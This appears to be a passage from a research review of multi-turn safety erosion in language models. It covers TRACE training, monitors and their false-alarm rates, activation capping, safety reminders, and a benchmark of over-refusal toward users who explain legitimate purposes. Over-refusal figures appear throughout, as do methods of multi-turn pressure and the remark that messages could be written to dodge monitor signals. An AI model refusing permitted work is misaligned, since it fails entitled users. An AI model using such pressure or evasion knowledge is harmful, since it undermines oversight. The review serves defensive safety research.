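TRACE did best on both measures. Its training data came from five of the seven ways of provoking failures, and on those five the average failure rate fell from 79.0% to 12.5%. On the other two it fell from 64.6% to 19.6%, so the training also helped against unfamiliar pressure, though less. TRACE also cut the average failure rate of another model, Qwen3-8B, from 77.0% to 13.8%.

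In adversarial conversations, TRACE selected a full answer on 97% of first turns and a refusal on 76% of seventh turns. This is the reverse of erosion, but the messages changed from turn to turn, so these figures don't show whether TRACE keeps refusing the same request.

The over-refusal result has a bigger gap, because all the harmless prompts in the table were single requests. TRACE found almost no signs of manipulation in harmless conversations, but that is weak evidence if those conversations avoided sensitive topics. Miah and colleagues could hold back some of their sensitive conversations from training and report how often the model refuses the last request.

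The method also adds about 250 tokens of reasoning per turn in harmless conversations and 520 in adversarial ones. Scores on four of five general ability tests fell by up to 1.9 points, and the fifth rose by 6.7. The researchers warn that someone who knows which signs the model checks for could write messages that avoid them.

### Monitoring conversations in use

A monitor checks conversations as they happen and can block a reply or refer the case to a person. Anthropic uses real-time probes and later review. The company acknowledges that its cybersecurity classifiers for Fable 5.1 still block some harmless or borderline work. A blocked reply is no different from a refusal to the user, so a developer should count both when measuring over-refusal.

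False alarms matter because harmful conversations are rare. Suppose users pursue a prohibited aim in one conversation in 1,000, and a monitor flags 95% of those conversations and 5% of the rest. Among 100,000 conversations, it flags 95 harmful ones and 4,995 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct.

Monitors can also work well in one setting and poorly in another. In Miah and colleagues' tests, the embedding filter cut failures from 86.7% to 7.5% under one kind of pressure, but only from 98.3% to 87.4% under another. The five guardrails in *MTMCS-Bench* also prevented only some failures.

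A developer with access to the activations might set an alarm for when the refusal projection falls below a threshold, but this would also flag a large share of ordinary conversations, since their projections are low too. In the two-number example, an alarm set at 2 would go off for the average answered prompt, whose projection is −0.4.

Li, Zhang and colleagues propose two stages of monitoring instead. The first would check the opening turns for a professional role combined with a softened request. The second would raise an alarm only if the refusal signal keeps falling while the activations become increasingly tied to a role introduced earlier. They state that harmless conversations lack this combination, but they did not test it as a detector and so have no false-alarm rate.

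The false-positive rate may not be low, because real nurses and security engineers also mention their jobs when they ask for help. In a long, harmless story told by one character, the link to the role could strengthen while the refusal signal falls. Requiring that the signal never rise could also miss real failures. If the signal has an independent 90% chance of falling at each step, it falls at all six steps of a seven-turn conversation only 53% of the time.

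A more direct detector would look for a high harmfulness signal together with a low refusal signal. Husieva and Alvarez's results make this plausible, since harmful conversations stayed recognisable even when the models failed. Either detector would need testing on harmful, technical and fictional conversations of equal length, because a probe trained on single prompts may not measure the same thing in a conversation. Evaluators should report how many harmful conversations the detector catches at a fixed false-alarm rate, and how many turns before the first failure it catches them.

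### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues change the activations while the model runs. Their method, activation capping, stops the projection on the Assistant Axis from falling below a set value, τ. It targets the drift they had seen in emotional and philosophical conversations. At each chosen layer, the activation h becomes

new h = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

where v is the axis, scaled to length 1. If the projection h · v is at least τ, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Otherwise the formula adds just enough of v to bring the projection up to τ. Suppose v = (0.8, 0.6) and τ = 3. The activation (1, 2) has a projection of 2, so it becomes (1.8, 2.6), which has a projection of 3. The activation (3, 2) already has a projection of 3.6 and stays the same. Despite its name, the cap is a lower limit.

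To set τ, the researchers collected projections from 912,000 replies, some in the model's default character and some in other roles. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. They also report that the default assistant's average projection is near the 25th percentile. This is odd, because the default assistant should score higher on this axis than most of the other characters. Anyone who repeats the work should check whether the percentiles are counted from the lowest projection or the highest.

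Capping one layer was not enough. The best settings capped layers 46–53 of 64 in Qwen3-32B and layers 56–71 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B at every token.

Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 harmful requests paired with instructions to play a harmful character. It did not lower performance on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, such requests had produced harmful replies 65–89% of the time, so a relative cut of 60% would leave 26–36%. The researchers also seem to have chosen the settings using the same prompts, which would make the result look somewhat better than it would on new ones.

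The evidence from longer conversations is limited to a few case studies. Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with capping, and the models stopped encouraging delusions, isolation and suicidal thoughts. They did not measure how often the models refused the same request at successive turns. Capped models often redirected the user to something harmless instead of refusing, so counting only refusals would miss much of the benefit. None of the four ability tests covered fiction or harmless role-play, where capping could do the most damage because users want the model to leave its default character.

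### Changing the context

Later messages in a conversation can also bring refusals back. In one of Lu and colleagues' case studies, an uncapped Qwen model played a harmful character and consistently gave unethical information. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its projection returned to the assistant's usual range, and it refused the next harmful question in half of the samples. The harmful questions before and after were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that drift can reverse without any change to the model.

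Developers can add text to limit the erosion, but the amount of over-refusal this causes varies widely. The reminder in Miah and colleagues' comparison lowered failures by 31 points but also lowered full answers to harmless prompts by 32. In Anthropic's tests, the claude.ai system prompt improved results on conversations about suicide and self-harm by 34 points, while over-refusal rose from zero to only 0.45% of harmless single requests on the subject. The models and tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but added text evidently doesn't have to cause heavy over-refusal.

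In a small pilot, *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested whether the reminder needs repeating. They simulated nine users, each in three 12-turn conversations: one with periodic grounding prompts, one with a single safety framing, and one with no intervention. Two automatic judges scored all 27 conversations from −1 to 4 for how far the model endorsed unfounded beliefs, but the pilot did not measure refusals.

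Periodic grounding lowered the score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% interval 0.32 to 0.73). The p-value was 0.0078, close to the minimum possible with nine pairs, 0.0039 (2/512). Grounding and the single framing differed by only 0.03 points, with an interval from 0.20 in grounding's favour to 0.18 in the framing's. Repeating the prompts therefore added little or nothing over 12 turns.

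Liu and colleagues removed the intervention prompts before judging, but a classifier could still identify the condition from the remaining text 55.6% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. The judges may have picked up on the same differences in style. The study also used only nine simulated users, which is too few to conclude much about real ones.

In high-risk cases, OpenAI gives ChatGPT notes on earlier conversations. A separate model writes these notes, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score is concerning because a mistaken note could make ChatGPT refuse someone for a reason they can't see or correct. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes.

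### Users who explain a legitimate purpose

The easiest way to prevent erosion would be to train a model never to change its mind, but that would fail users who supply a relevant fact. *Useless but Safe?*, from April 2026, measured what such users stand to lose. It used 398 requests that looked harmful but came with a harmless purpose, and simulated 5,970 conversations with each of 14 models. (The paper gives their length as 4–12 turns but counts single messages, so each contains two to six replies.)

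For each request, the researchers listed about 18 pieces of information that the user legitimately needed, leaving out anything that could enable misuse. They then counted how many of these the model supplied. They also counted the conversations in which at least one reply scored 4 or more out of 5 for harmfulness.

| Model | Needs met by first reply | Needs met without clarification | Needs met with clarification | Harmful first replies | Harmful conversations with clarification |
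|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 28.5% | 49.9% | 7.9% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 42.8% | 65.4% | 4.3% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 37.6% | 48.6% | 74.8% | 7.8% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 31.4% | 57.4% | 18.1% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6% | 49.6% | 75.2% | 9.4% | 65.0% |

Across 14 models, the first reply met 10.5–37.6% of the user's needs, and conversations with clarification met 37.0–75.2%. Part of that gain comes from having several replies. Compared with conversations that had several replies but no clarification, clarification added 17 to 37 percentage points, depending on the model. Users would lose roughly that much help if a model didn't take into account what they said about their purpose.

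Clarification also made every model more likely to give a harmful reply. Extra attempts explain some of this increase, but if Qwen3-Next-80B's four replies were independent and each as likely to be harmful as its first, only about a third of conversations would include a harmful reply, and 65% did. Some of the harm was also unnecessary for being helpful, since GPT-5-mini met almost exactly as many needs as Qwen3-Next-80B but gave a harmful reply in less than half as many conversations.

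Some of Qwen3-Next-80B's decline looks more like erosion. On the five-point scale, its average worst harmfulness score rose from 1.5 at the first reply to 3.9 with clarification, and to 3.3 when users only pushed back, rephrased or made small talk. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 1.5 to 2.1 with clarification and to 1.7 without it.

The results also depended on what users said. In turns where users explained their purpose, models met 16.4 points more of their needs than average, but harmfulness rose by 0.32. When users also repeated the request in the same message, the gain was similar (14.9 points), but harmfulness rose by 0.84. When users pushed back without adding information, models met 7.1 points fewer of their needs, and replies were no safer.

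The benchmark's users were telling the truth, but someone with a harmful aim could send the same explanation, and the model would have to treat both users alike. The checklist already excludes information that could enable misuse, so a model can meet the listed needs without relying on the user's honesty. Testing TRACE, or a model with activation capping, on these conversations would show whether their protection holds when a user gives a plausible explanation and whether honest users still get the information they need.
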